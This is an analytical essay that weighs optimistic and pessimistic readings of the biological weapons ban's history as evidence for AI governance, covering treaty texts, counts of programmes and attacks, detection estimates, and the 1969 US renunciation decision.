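# What the bioweapons record says about the prospects for AI governance: the optimistic and pessimistic readings

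## The ban on biological weapons and the two readings of its record

A biological weapon is a living agent or toxin, together with its means of delivery, meant to cause disease or death in people, animals or plants. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or holding such weapons. As far as anyone knows, no state has used them on a large scale since 1945. People debating how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) have cited that history for more than twenty-five years. Some take it as proof that governments can give up a dangerous technology, while others think biological weapons were so easy to give up that the history proves very little.

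### What the two treaties ban

A toxin is a poison made by a living organism. Toxins do not reproduce, but the BWC covers them, including synthetic copies. *What are biological weapons*, a primer from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides a weapon into an agent and a delivery mechanism, and says almost any disease-causing organism or toxin could be the agent. A short list of forbidden materials therefore would not work. Hospitals, vaccine makers and universities also keep many of the same organisms for legitimate purposes.

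Governments outlawed the use of biological weapons long before they outlawed owning them. At a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for war. France suggested banning the use of gas instead, and Poland asked the conference to add bacteriological methods, according to a treaty history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The result was the Geneva Protocol. Under its one operative sentence, the parties accept the older bans on poison gas, "extend this prohibition to the use of bacteriological methods of warfare", and are bound only "as between themselves", according to the text kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a centenary analysis, notes from this wording that the biological ban was an extension of a rule about gas.

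The Protocol banned only the "use" of biological weapons, so a party could research, produce and stockpile them without violating it. The ban applied only "as between themselves", so parties owed nothing to states outside the treaty. Many parties also ratified with reservations, commonly keeping a right to reply in kind, which made the Protocol closer in practice to a promise not to use the weapons first. It had no provisions for verification, meaning declarations, inspections and other ways to check that parties comply with a treaty.

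The BWC closed that gap in 15 short articles. In Article I, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* sets it out, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain agents or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same article rules out weapons and delivery equipment intended for hostile use of those agents. (The verb "use" is missing from the undertaking, though UNODA counts use among the things the treaty "effectively" prohibits. A state can hardly use what it may not acquire.)

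The ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This definition does not go out of date, because it automatically covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) calls the definition resilient for this reason, but identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the lack of verification that follows from it. Both the resilience and the weakness come from defining the ban by purpose. An inspector can count missile silos, but much of the equipment in a biological weapons plant would also be normal in a vaccine plant.

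Article II obliges each party to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. No outside body monitored compliance, and in the United States the heads of federal agencies certified to the president that they had complied by 26 December 1975. Article III forbids helping anyone else to acquire the weapons, and Article IV requires each state to impose the ban at home.

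The treaty gives parties two ways to respond to suspected cheating. They can consult one another under Article V, or they can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI and ask for an investigation, with which all parties promise to cooperate. The Council's five permanent members, including the United States, Britain and Russia, can each veto a decision to investigate, so the Council cannot investigate any of them without that country's consent. Article X protects peaceful uses of biology and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those uses.

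The BWC has no inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared it with four other security arrangements and found that it relies on national commitments and voluntary information-sharing, with no formal process for inspections. The contrast is sharpest with the ban on chemical weapons, under which an international organisation can send inspectors to any member state. The BWC nevertheless has 189 parties, according to *Biological weapons*, a page from the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD). Its weak verification may even have helped to attract states, since joining places little burden on them.

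Eight dates give the outline:

- 17 June 1925: states sign the Geneva Protocol.
- 25 November 1969: President Nixon renounces the American offensive programme (organised state work to obtain or keep biological weapons, as opposed to work on protection against them).
- 10 April 1972: the BWC opens for signature.
- 26 March 1975: the BWC enters into force.
- 1992: Russia admits that the Soviet Union ran a secret offensive programme in breach of the treaty.
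- July 2001: the United States rejects a draft inspection protocol, and the negotiations collapse.
- September 2025: President Trump tells the UN General Assembly that the United States will lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system.
- 2027: the parties are due to hold their Tenth Review Conference.

The parties to the convention still have not agreed on how to verify compliance. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that the American proposal could improve how the parties collect and compare information, but could not create a verification regime they have never agreed to. Compliance and verification was one of seven topics before the working group that met in August 2026. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its report, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing.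 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

### Two arguments from one history

Optimists and pessimists about AI governance agree on nearly all of these dates. They disagree about what caused what, and about how much of it carries over to AI. Put as an argument, the optimistic reading (the view that the record shows arms control can hold back a dangerous technology) goes like this:

1. Capable states could build biological weapons and had some reason to want them.
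2. Most of those states gave the weapons up or never started, and none has used them on a large scale since 1945.
3. The treaty, together with a taboo (a shared revulsion that makes a weapon unacceptable whatever its usefulness), did part of the work.
4. AI resembles biological weapons on the features that made control possible.

Therefore states have a fair chance of controlling dangerous AI by agreement.

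The claim about what states did is hard to check because it conflates non-use with restraint. Non-use is the absence of attacks, and a state can have a secret arsenal without using it. Restraint is a decision not to build, keep or use a technology that is within reach. A country shows no restraint by going without biological weapons if it has no laboratories to make them and no enemies that would give it a reason to want them. Its signature on the BWC is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

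The pessimistic reading has three premises:

1. Restraint was cheap. Biological weapons had little military utility (what a weapon adds to a state's ability to win or deter, given its other weapons), so states gave up little.
2. Cheating went unpunished. The Soviet Union, the largest violator, ran its programme for years under the treaty and paid no serious price.
3. The ban never had to deal with a profitable hazard, meaning a dangerous technology that earns its makers money, so that controlling it costs them income.

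Therefore the record gives little reason to expect that states will control AI.

The optimists need all four of their premises to hold at least to some degree, and their conclusion fails if any one of them fails badly. By contrast, each of the pessimists' premises weakens the case for optimism on its own. If historians showed that biological weapons were militarily valuable after all, the pessimists' points about punishment and profit would be unaffected.

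On the other hand, the pessimists' premises are in tension. A government would not secretly build the world's largest biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had just joined, if it considered the weapons worthless. Stronger evidence of Soviet cheating therefore weakens the claim that everyone found the weapons useless. The point about profit is not a criticism of the BWC, because an optimist can accept it fully and still hold that the treaty worked as a ban on weapons.

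### Who cites the record, and for what

The best-known early appeal to the bioweapons record came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He saw one realistic answer, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His "shining example" was the American abandonment of biological weapons. He reasoned that the United States was safer without these weapons because they would take enormous effort to create, but others could then duplicate them easily.

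Joy's example is narrower than he made it sound, because he was praising a unilateral decision, taken without preconditions and before the treaty. It is evidence that a state can see its own interest in stopping, but much weaker evidence that rivals can bind one another. Joy also conceded most of the pessimistic case. He wrote that the new technologies were "naturally much more commercial than military" and that policing them would take a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. No such regime existed in 2000. Diplomats were still drafting one, and their talks failed the next year.

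The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments Joy feared were inevitable. He argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have used the record with fewer reservations. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), with more than 34,000 signatures, asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It compared AI researchers to the chemists and biologists who supported agreements that "have successfully prohibited chemical and biological weapons". That is correct as a statement of law, but as a description of how states behaved it leaves out the Soviet programme. The comparison with biological weapons is weakest where the letter describes autonomous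 weapons as cheap, easy to mass-produce and likely to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", which implies that armies would very much want them. A later version for health workers, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* from the "Global Health Community", cites the medical profession's calls for bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The most recent large campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on enforceable international limits for AI by the end of 2026. In the FAQ accompanying its French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the organisers cite the BWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both agreed during the Cold War, as proof that states can cooperate "despite mutual distrust and hostility". This modest claim is fair. The organisers want a future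 treaty to have auditable verification and an independent oversight body, and for these they take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model rather than the BWC. They add that the later chemical weapons treaty "went further" than the BWC because it had a body to verify destruction.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the sceptical case in a forum thread, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). He doubted that a "warning shot", an AI accident short of catastrophe, would make governments act sensibly. His evidence was that, after COVID-19, governments had not managed to ban gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, even though it had little money behind it. He thought the economic forces behind AI were far larger.

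Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later signed the red-lines call, answered that COVID was a single case. He asked for examples of governments doing well on harder problems and suggested, "Maybe banning bioweapons?" Kaj Sotala replied with a remark he remembered from the researcher Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". The examples Sotala recalled were chemical weapons, ozone-destroying CFCs and human cloning. He did not mention biological weapons, so applying the remark to them extends it. The commenter LawrenceC added that AI research was far more useful than many military technologies that states had failed to ban, and "super financially profitable, instead of being expensive to maintain".

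A commenter in the thread called Mau disagreed, pointing to the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which plenty of states had strong reasons to want. Under the copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader quoted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to the nuclear comparison, that bombs "did not produce streams of gold". These are quick remarks (Kokotajlo's suggestion is followed by "Idk"), and nobody in the thread examined the bioweapons record, but they are useful as hypotheses. "Nobody wanted them" is the premise that states gave up little by holding back, and "streams of gold" is the premise about profit.

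### Which AI governance?

The people in this argument want different things for AI. Some want to ban a single use, such as autonomous weapons or letting a machine make nuclear launch decisions. Some want to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The red-lines organisers give as a possible example a ban on building systems that can significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Others want binding safety rules, such as licences and compulsory audits, that would let companies keep building and selling AI.

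The bioweapons record is more relevant to some AI governance proposals than to others. A ban on one use of AI closely resembles the Geneva Protocol and Article I of the BWC, which forbid a hostile purpose without restricting the science. A limit on frontier development would restrict the general capability itself. The equivalent in biology would have been a treaty against advanced microbiology, whereas Article X of the BWC promotes the exchange of biological knowledge and materials for peaceful purposes. Binding safety rules resemble the inspections that the BWC's parties have never agreed to, which would have covered ordinary companies and laboratories. Success with the BWC could therefore justify some hope for a ban on autonomous weapons but almost none for a cap on frontier models.

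Testing the premises starts with a count of programmes and attacks, because the amount of restraint to be explained is in dispute. The causes come next, including what states gave up when they renounced the weapons and whether the treaty and the taboo changed what they would otherwise have done. What happened to the states that broke the ban helps test the charge that cheating goes unpunished, and the collapse of the inspection talks in 2001 is the closest the record comes to testing the claim about profit. The feature-by-feature comparison of AI with biological weapons depends on those results, so it follows them. The next step is to ask how far the evidence should shift anyone's expectations, using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The verdict between the two readings comes last.

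## Counting programmes and attacks

Whether the bioweapons record looks encouraging depends a good deal on what one counts. The optimistic reading draws on the absence of known large attacks since 1945, and the pessimistic reading on the number of offensive programmes, which peaked in the late 1970s, a few years after the BWC took effect. People also cite how few states openly hold the weapons and how many have joined the treaty. These two figures are the easiest to establish, but they are the weakest evidence of what governments do in secret.

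### Large-scale use

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, found only one case of large-scale use since 1900, the Japanese attacks on China during the Second World War. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, called these attacks the most extensive use of biological weapons and wrote that almost all the known victims were Chinese, mostly civilians. The two works share an author, so their agreement is not an independent check. Estimates of the death toll are very rough. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Japan*, gives tens of thousands and perhaps as many as 200,000.

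States have also used biological weapons on a small scale. Germany ran the first organised state campaign, a series of sabotage operations during the First World War. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, write that Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa have probably used the weapons since 1945. In each case intelligence services or special forces used them for assassinations and other small operations. Carus judged the known uses since 1945 to be essentially no more advanced than the German sabotage.

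The record has one large campaign before the end of 1945 and none after it. That zero is less surprising than it looks, though it is the best number the optimists have. If large-scale use happened at random and at a steady rate of one campaign in 45 years, the rate from 1900 to 1945, the 81 years since then would contain 81/45 = 1.8 campaigns on average. The chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.8), or about 17%, even if nothing relevant had changed in 1945.

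This calculation is crude. The rate is based on a single event, and many more countries have had capable laboratories since 1945 than before, which makes the absence of large attacks more surprising than a 17% chance. That absence is still moderate evidence that something changed, but it would be a mistake to count each of the eighty years as a separate success.

### Offensive programmes

Cross and Carus estimate that only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. Seven states pursued them between the world wars. The number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. The United States government now says that two states have programmes, and it has lesser suspicions about two more.

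The trend depends on the starting date. In the first years after 1975, a treaty was in force and more programmes were running than ever before. From that peak to 2025, the number of programmes fell by 60% to 80%, depending on whether the two less certain cases count. The share of countries with programmes fell even faster, because there are more countries now. In the late 1970s, when the UN had about 150 members, ten programmes meant that about 7% of countries had one. Today's two to four programmes put the share at 1% to 2%. The counts don't show what caused either trend. The fall could have come from the treaty, the weapons' limited usefulness or changes of government.

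Cross and Carus call the current number of states pursuing biological weapons "an all-time low". Taken literally, that is wrong, since no state seems to have had an active programme in 1920, but the number is the lowest since the Second World War if the American assessments are roughly right.

An earlier survey by Carus, reported by Cross and Klotz, counted 23 countries from 1915 to 2015. Of these, 15 had known programmes, four probably had one and four possibly did, so about a third of the total is uncertain. Carus thought that probably no more than eight programmes operated at any one time, against ten in the later paper, and he put the peak around 1990 rather than in the late 1970s. He also cautioned that the information on most programmes was sparse and sometimes came from a single source, so differences of this size are unsurprising. Both counts put the peak after the treaty took effect,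 so the pessimists' point holds either way.

A teaching page from A.T. Still University, an American medical university, has a different list, which gives 15 states and the year each started its programme. Nine of the 15 started by 1945. Seven of those nine started between the wars, the same number that Cross and Carus give, but the two groups of seven cannot be identical, because Cross and Carus discuss a Polish programme from the 1930s and Poland is not on the university's list. Rhodesia, one of the three states that probably used biological weapons after 1945, is also missing from the list. Sources disagree about dates too. The university's list has Britain starting in 1936, while the University of Bradford's *Background Brief 1* has it starting in 1940. The list has South Africa starting in the mid-1980s, while Cross and Klotz give 1981.

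Programmes are hard to count partly because it is unclear what qualifies as one. During the Second World War, as Cross and Carus note, the SS pursued offensive biological work against Hitler's explicit orders, and it is unclear whether that work counts as a programme of the German state. Rhodesia's political leaders tried hard to distance themselves from work in which they were complicit. Most programmes since 1945 belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted a means of assassination. These programmes broke the same norm as an army's preparations to attack a city, but they posed a very different danger.

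The programmes also differed enormously in size, which a simple count doesn't show. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never had effective weapons. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades, and only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have become able to disseminate agents on a large scale. Twenty programmes of 100 people each would employ 2,000 people, at most a tenth of the Soviet workforce. The treaty therefore looks much less successful when measured by the number of people employed than by the number of states with programmes. Most countries had no programme, but the country with by far the largest one joined the treaty and continued its work until at least 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

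### Open possession and treaty membership

Only the United States and Egypt have disclosed a biological weapons programme while it was running. President Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992 but gave assurances that it was over, so Russia does not count as a third case. No government claims to hold biological weapons today, whereas nuclear weapons programmes are often public.

Optimists can fairly take this secrecy as a sign that the weapons carry a stigma. Cross and Carus doubt that norms explain much of the record, but they concede that the near-universal wish to hide these programmes suggests that norms and agreements influence how states see them. But governments were secretive about biological weapons well before the 1972 treaty. If only two states ever disclosed a live programme, open possession was already rare before the treaty, and its absence now is a small change.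 Secrecy also makes every other count less reliable, so a pessimist could argue that the stigma has led states to hide their programmes without ending them.

Treaty membership favours the optimistic reading most strongly but deserves the least weight. The treaty has 189 parties, and only eight states remain outside it. The wiki article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists them as Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia and Syria. Egypt and Israel have both been credibly accused of having had programmes, though Cross and Carus call the reporting dated and know of no reliable reports that the activity continued into this century. But the states under the most suspicion today are all members, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments entrusted with keeping the treaty's official texts.

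Membership and the number of suspected programmes can also rise together. When Cross and Klotz wrote, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the treaty had 183 parties, and the United States had attributed an offensive programme only to North Korea in its latest assessment. Six more states have joined since, and the United States now attributes programmes to two countries. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly found in its review of 2025 that the treaty's fiftieth anniversary had reaffirmed the strength of the norm while underscoring how hard it was to turn that norm into effective institutions.

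### Who stands accused today

Most claims about current programmes trace back to one government. Every year American officials review whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments, and the April 2025 edition is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). It covers four countries in connection with biological weapons, but the accusations differ in strength, as Cross and Carus's summary makes clear:

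- **Russia** and **North Korea** have offensive programmes.
- **Iran** retains an intent to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes.
- **China** is engaged in activities that raise concerns about its compliance.

That makes two, three or four programmes, depending on how strict one is. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's assessment that the country "has a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, and adds that it has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The department is much less definite about China. The 2024 edition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, referred to the "possible development of toxins for military purposes". The Washington Times (2025) reported that the 2025 edition repeated concerns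 about China's failure to disclose information and described Chinese military researchers using AI in biological and toxin work with potential military applications.

These distinctions easily get lost. The Washington Times reported that Russia, North Korea and Iran were conducting research that "raises concerns" about compliance, which is much weaker than saying that two of them have offensive programmes. Others make the opposite mistake and assume that all four countries under suspicion have arsenals.

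None of the four governments admits to a current programme, and all four belong to the BWC, so each has formally promised not to have one. Russia has also alleged for a decade that the United States and others run biological weapons programmes, in what Cross and Carus call a disinformation campaign. A denial is very weak evidence either way, because a government would issue one whether or not it had a secret programme. Nobody can check a denial about biological weapons the way international inspectors can check claims about chemical weapons. China declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997 and says it has dismantled it, and by 2024 inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections to verify this.

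The American judgments have changed over time. Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, reported in 2005 that the State Department was accusing Russia of still maintaining an offensive programme. By 2020, according to Cross and Klotz, the department still had compliance concerns about Russia but attributed an offensive programme only to North Korea. In 2025 the department again listed Russia among the states with offensive programmes. Russia may have stopped its programme and restarted it, but it is at least as plausible that the evidence changed, or that officials changed how much evidence they required before making the accusation. A dip around 2020 in a chart of these annual findings may therefore not reflect any change in the programmes themselves.

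### How intelligence gets it wrong

Spy agencies have made large errors about biological weapons in both directions. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated German capabilities. According to the University of Bradford, Britain began its research in response. In the American case, however, Cross and Carus think poorly sourced reports about Germany served to justify a programme that officials and scientific advisers already wanted. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence reported an active biological weapons programme there, but searchers found none afterwards.

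The wartime governments that overestimated Germany's programme seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's, the one that killed people in large numbers. Late in the Cold War, American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet effort. Cross and Carus recall that, at a workshop around 2005, a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

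Such mistakes happen because there is usually so little to see. Research on biological weapons looks almost exactly like civilian science, and states rarely keep stockpiles. Large programmes have tended to rely on plants that could produce and fill weapons when needed, so even a spy who located one might find it idle. Cross and Carus warn that when direct evidence is missing, analysts fall back on assumptions. They may suppose that a government that once wanted the weapons must still want them, or that one with capable scientists must have them working on weapons. The first assumption was especially tempting in Iraq's case, because Iraq had once run a real programme.

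Political pressure makes programmes harder to count. In 2005, when John Bolton was a nominee for ambassador to the UN, American senators disagreed over whether the intelligence supported his earlier claims about biological weapons activity in Cuba.

A count of bioweapons programmes can have the right total and still be wrong about which states kept their word. An imaginary programme in one country might offset an undetected one elsewhere, so the errors cancel out in the total even though both countries are misclassified.

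### How many programmes might be missing

A simple calculation helps to show how much undetected programmes could matter. Let N be the true number of programmes in the world and let d be the probability that outsiders detect any given one. On average, they will detect d × N programmes. If they know of K programmes, a natural estimate of the true number is therefore

N ≈ K / d.

With two known programmes, the estimate is 4 if d = 0.5 and 8 if d = 0.25. The table also covers the case where all four countries named by the State Department have programmes, and the case where one of the two firm accusations is false.

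| Chance of detecting a programme (d) | Two known programmes | All four accused states have one | One of the two accusations is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The calculation assumes that every programme is equally easy to detect, that detecting one does not affect the chance of detecting another, and that the known programmes are real. All three assumptions are doubtful. A large military effort leaves traces such as special units, training exercises and written doctrine, while a few scientists working for a security service may leave none, so d is probably lower for small programmes. Detection can also be partial. The worst mistake about the Soviet programme concerned its size, and no value of d would correct for that.

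Even if the assumptions held, the estimate would be an average with a wide spread. At d = 0.5, the chance of detecting exactly two programmes is 37.5% if the true total is three or four, 25% if it is two, and about 23% if it is six. Knowing of two programmes therefore does little to show whether there were two or six.

No one knows the value of d, and the BWC does little to raise it. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that the treaty's lack of verification weakens detection. The historical surveys hint faintly at how low d could be. After decades of defections, confessions and archive research, eight of the 23 countries in Carus's earlier survey were still only probable or possible cases.

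Those decades of research also make it harder to judge the apparent fall in programmes since the 1970s. Historians counting the programmes of the late 1970s know what Yeltsin admitted in 1992 and what South Africa acknowledged after the end of apartheid, while anyone counting today's programmes has only today's intelligence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we now know of 80% of the programmes from the late 1970s but only 25% of those running today. The ten known programmes from the late 1970s would then imply a true total of 12.5, and the two known today would imply eight, a fall of 36% instead of 80%. The decline may still be real, but optimists should not quote the drop from ten to two as if the two figures were equally reliable.

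Even allowing for undetected programmes, it is safe to conclude that most states have no biological weapons. The world has nearly 200 states. For half of them to have secret programmes when outsiders know of only two, d would have to be about 0.02, meaning that outsiders miss 98 programmes out of every 100. That is very hard to believe after a century of defectors, coups, lost wars and opened archives. It is much less safe to conclude that nearly all the states with the means and a motive have held back, because that group is far smaller and four or six hidden programmes could make up a sizeable part of it.

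Large attacks are much harder to hide than programmes. A secret programme may amount to a few locked rooms, but a large attack sends people to hospital, and the country under attack has a strong reason to publicise it. If outsiders would identify 95% of large attacks as attacks, the chance that three separate ones since 1945 all escaped notice would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one in 8,000. If outsiders detect only a quarter of programmes, the chance of missing three in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. An attack could pass for a natural outbreak, so 95% may be too high, but even at 80% the chance of missing all three attacks would be under 1%.

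The count of small attacks is less certain. Cross and Carus note that covert use of biological weapons against internal enemies has usually gone undetected, and that most known cases came to light only through disclosures years later. A poisoning that kills one dissident may look like an ordinary illness. The count of three states that probably used biological weapons on a small scale after 1945 is therefore a minimum, whereas the count of zero large attacks is probably correct.

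## Whether giving up the weapons was cheap

Pessimists say that few states seem to have biological weapons because those that renounced them gave up little of value. The United States is the best case for testing this explanation. It was one of only two countries known to have developed the ability to spread agents on a large scale, it renounced its programme in 1969, and it has since declassified much of what officials told one another while they were deciding.

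Giving up a weapon could be "cheap" in three senses. The weapon may do little, in which case giving it up shows no real restraint. It may work but do the same job as another weapon, in which case giving it up shows some restraint, but only states with a substitute can follow the example. Or a state that gives it up may be hardly worse off than if it had kept its own, even if a rival secretly keeps the weapon. In that case states can sign a treaty without inspections, which they could not safely do if the weapon gave a cheat a decisive advantage.

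### What the United States had in 1969

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a programme with a laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas. The arsenal had seven living agents, five for use against people and two against crops, and the Army had also developed two toxins. Some agents were meant to kill and others, called incapacitants, to make people too ill to fight. The lethal weapons were officially for deterrence and retaliation, but the United States reserved the option of using incapacitants first. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, says Nixon ended it just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years.

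The programme was small by military standards. Research cost around $20 million a year, or one dollar in every 4,000 of a defence budget of roughly $80 billion. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the Army's laboratory had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in its weapons. Officers needed to know how many aircraft to send, which was hard to work out because for most agents nobody knew what dose would make a person ill. Meselson thought the services never formally adopted a biological weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the filled munitions that Tucker and Mahan describe. The small budget also doesn't clearly show that the military placed little value on the weapons, since low cost was one of their attractions.

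In the 1960s the United States tested the weapons in a series of large trials called Project 112, some of them at sea. Officials came to accept that the weapons could cover a wide area. In a summary for the 1969 policy review, the National Security Council staff wrote that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. But they also called the agents relatively uncontrollable and unreliable, with effects that were difficult to predict.

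It was much easier to measure in trials how far an agent spread than to learn what it would do to an enemy population. Vincent McRae of the White House science office told colleagues in October 1969 that there was little data for judging the weapons' effectiveness, even in an attack on an island, the military's own example. The tests therefore showed that the weapons might do enormous harm that commanders could not predict well enough to use in their plans, not that the weapons failed.

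### The policy review

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review on 30 April 1969. Four weeks later, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one covering chemical and biological weapons. By October, officials had four options for the biological programme.

| Option | Support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lethal and incapacitating weapons | Joint Chiefs of Staff | High political cost and doubtful military value |
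| Keep incapacitants only | Possibly the Joint Chiefs | Useful only in a first attack on a weak enemy |
| Research for both attack and defence | Possibly the Joint Chiefs | High political cost and doubtful value in attack |
| Research for defence only | Laird's office and the other agencies | Some offensive work is needed to test defences |

The arguments are clearest in *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the National Security Council's minutes of a 30 October meeting. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy spoke for the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services. He said the weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and that the United States could not test its defences without offensive weapons. He also wanted a range of possible responses to an attack. If a strict agreement limited nuclear weapons, he warned, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing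 to match it.

Vannoy's example of first use was spreading an incapacitant on an island to give people a high fever for a week or more. He conceded that some would die, possibly including children and the elderly. Kissinger asked whether everyone but the Joint Chiefs rejected the island argument. Ronald Spiers of the State Department answered that he thought there was a consensus for keeping only research, with enough offensive work to support defence.

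The Pentagon's civilian leaders recommended defensive research only. According to the staff summary, their main reason was that retaliating with biological weapons would be slow. The United States would have to notice that it had been attacked, mount a counterattack, and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, the weapons would probably be redundant. Lethal biological weapons therefore had "no clearly defined military utility", in the summary's words.

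Spiers said he could imagine circumstances in which the United States might use biological weapons first, but he thought it would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why it would then need biological weapons. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. When Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread east, Vannoy said the population could be prepared.

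The State Department had taken no formal position by this meeting, but Spiers later advised the secretary of state to support Laird. The science advisers went furthest, with the president's scientific advisory committee wanting the United States to renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the committee's study in a letter to Kissinger on 22 October (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). At the October meeting McRae said the military would probably choose biological weapons only in rare circumstances, because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response.

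These exchanges support the claim that biological weapons were redundant much better than the claim that they did little. Nobody at the meeting disputed Vannoy's point about civilians. The participants disagreed over whether a country with thousands of nuclear weapons needed another way to kill large populations, and the Joint Chiefs were isolated on this question. But Vannoy's warning about a nuclear agreement showed that the redundancy argument held only as long as the country kept its nuclear weapons.

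Some military historians think the dismissal went too far. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, argues that chemical and biological weapons at least offered a buffer between conventional and nuclear war, and strengthened American forces that expected to be outnumbered. This argument is reasonable for chemical weapons, which act quickly, but weaker for a biological weapon that takes days to work, because the battle might be over by then.

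### Public protest

Laird asked for the review partly because, as his request stated, he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near the Army's Utah test site after a nerve gas trial, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons.

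Congress was also restricting the weapons through a military procurement act, which became law on 19 November 1969, six days before Nixon announced his decision. With amendments passed the next year, the act limited the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological ones (*Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, 1970). These limits would have made the weapons harder to keep usable even if Nixon had sided with the Joint Chiefs.

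The staff summary listed political drawbacks for every option except defensive research, and described those of a full capability as "unacceptable". Nixon could also expect credit for stopping. DuBridge wanted extensive publicity to overcome public cynicism. Wampler cites a diary entry in which Nixon's chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, recorded the president boasting that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this. Nixon thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about".

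Protest probably explains the timing of the 1969 review better than its result. Kissinger remarked at the October meeting that the low priority of biological weapons had been a form of tacit arms control, and that high-level interest sometimes brings higher priority. Without the protests, a small programme with few supporters might have continued for years because nobody senior had a reason to look at it. But protesters were at least as angry about tear gas and herbicides, which the government kept.

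### What Nixon kept

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) sets out Nixon's decision of 25 November. The United States renounced all methods of biological warfare, including incapacitants, and confined its programme to defensive research. It kept chemical weapons for retaliation while promising not to use them first, and it exempted herbicides and tear gas from that promise. The memorandum retains the offensive chemical programme, although Wampler's introduction describes the decision as ending it.

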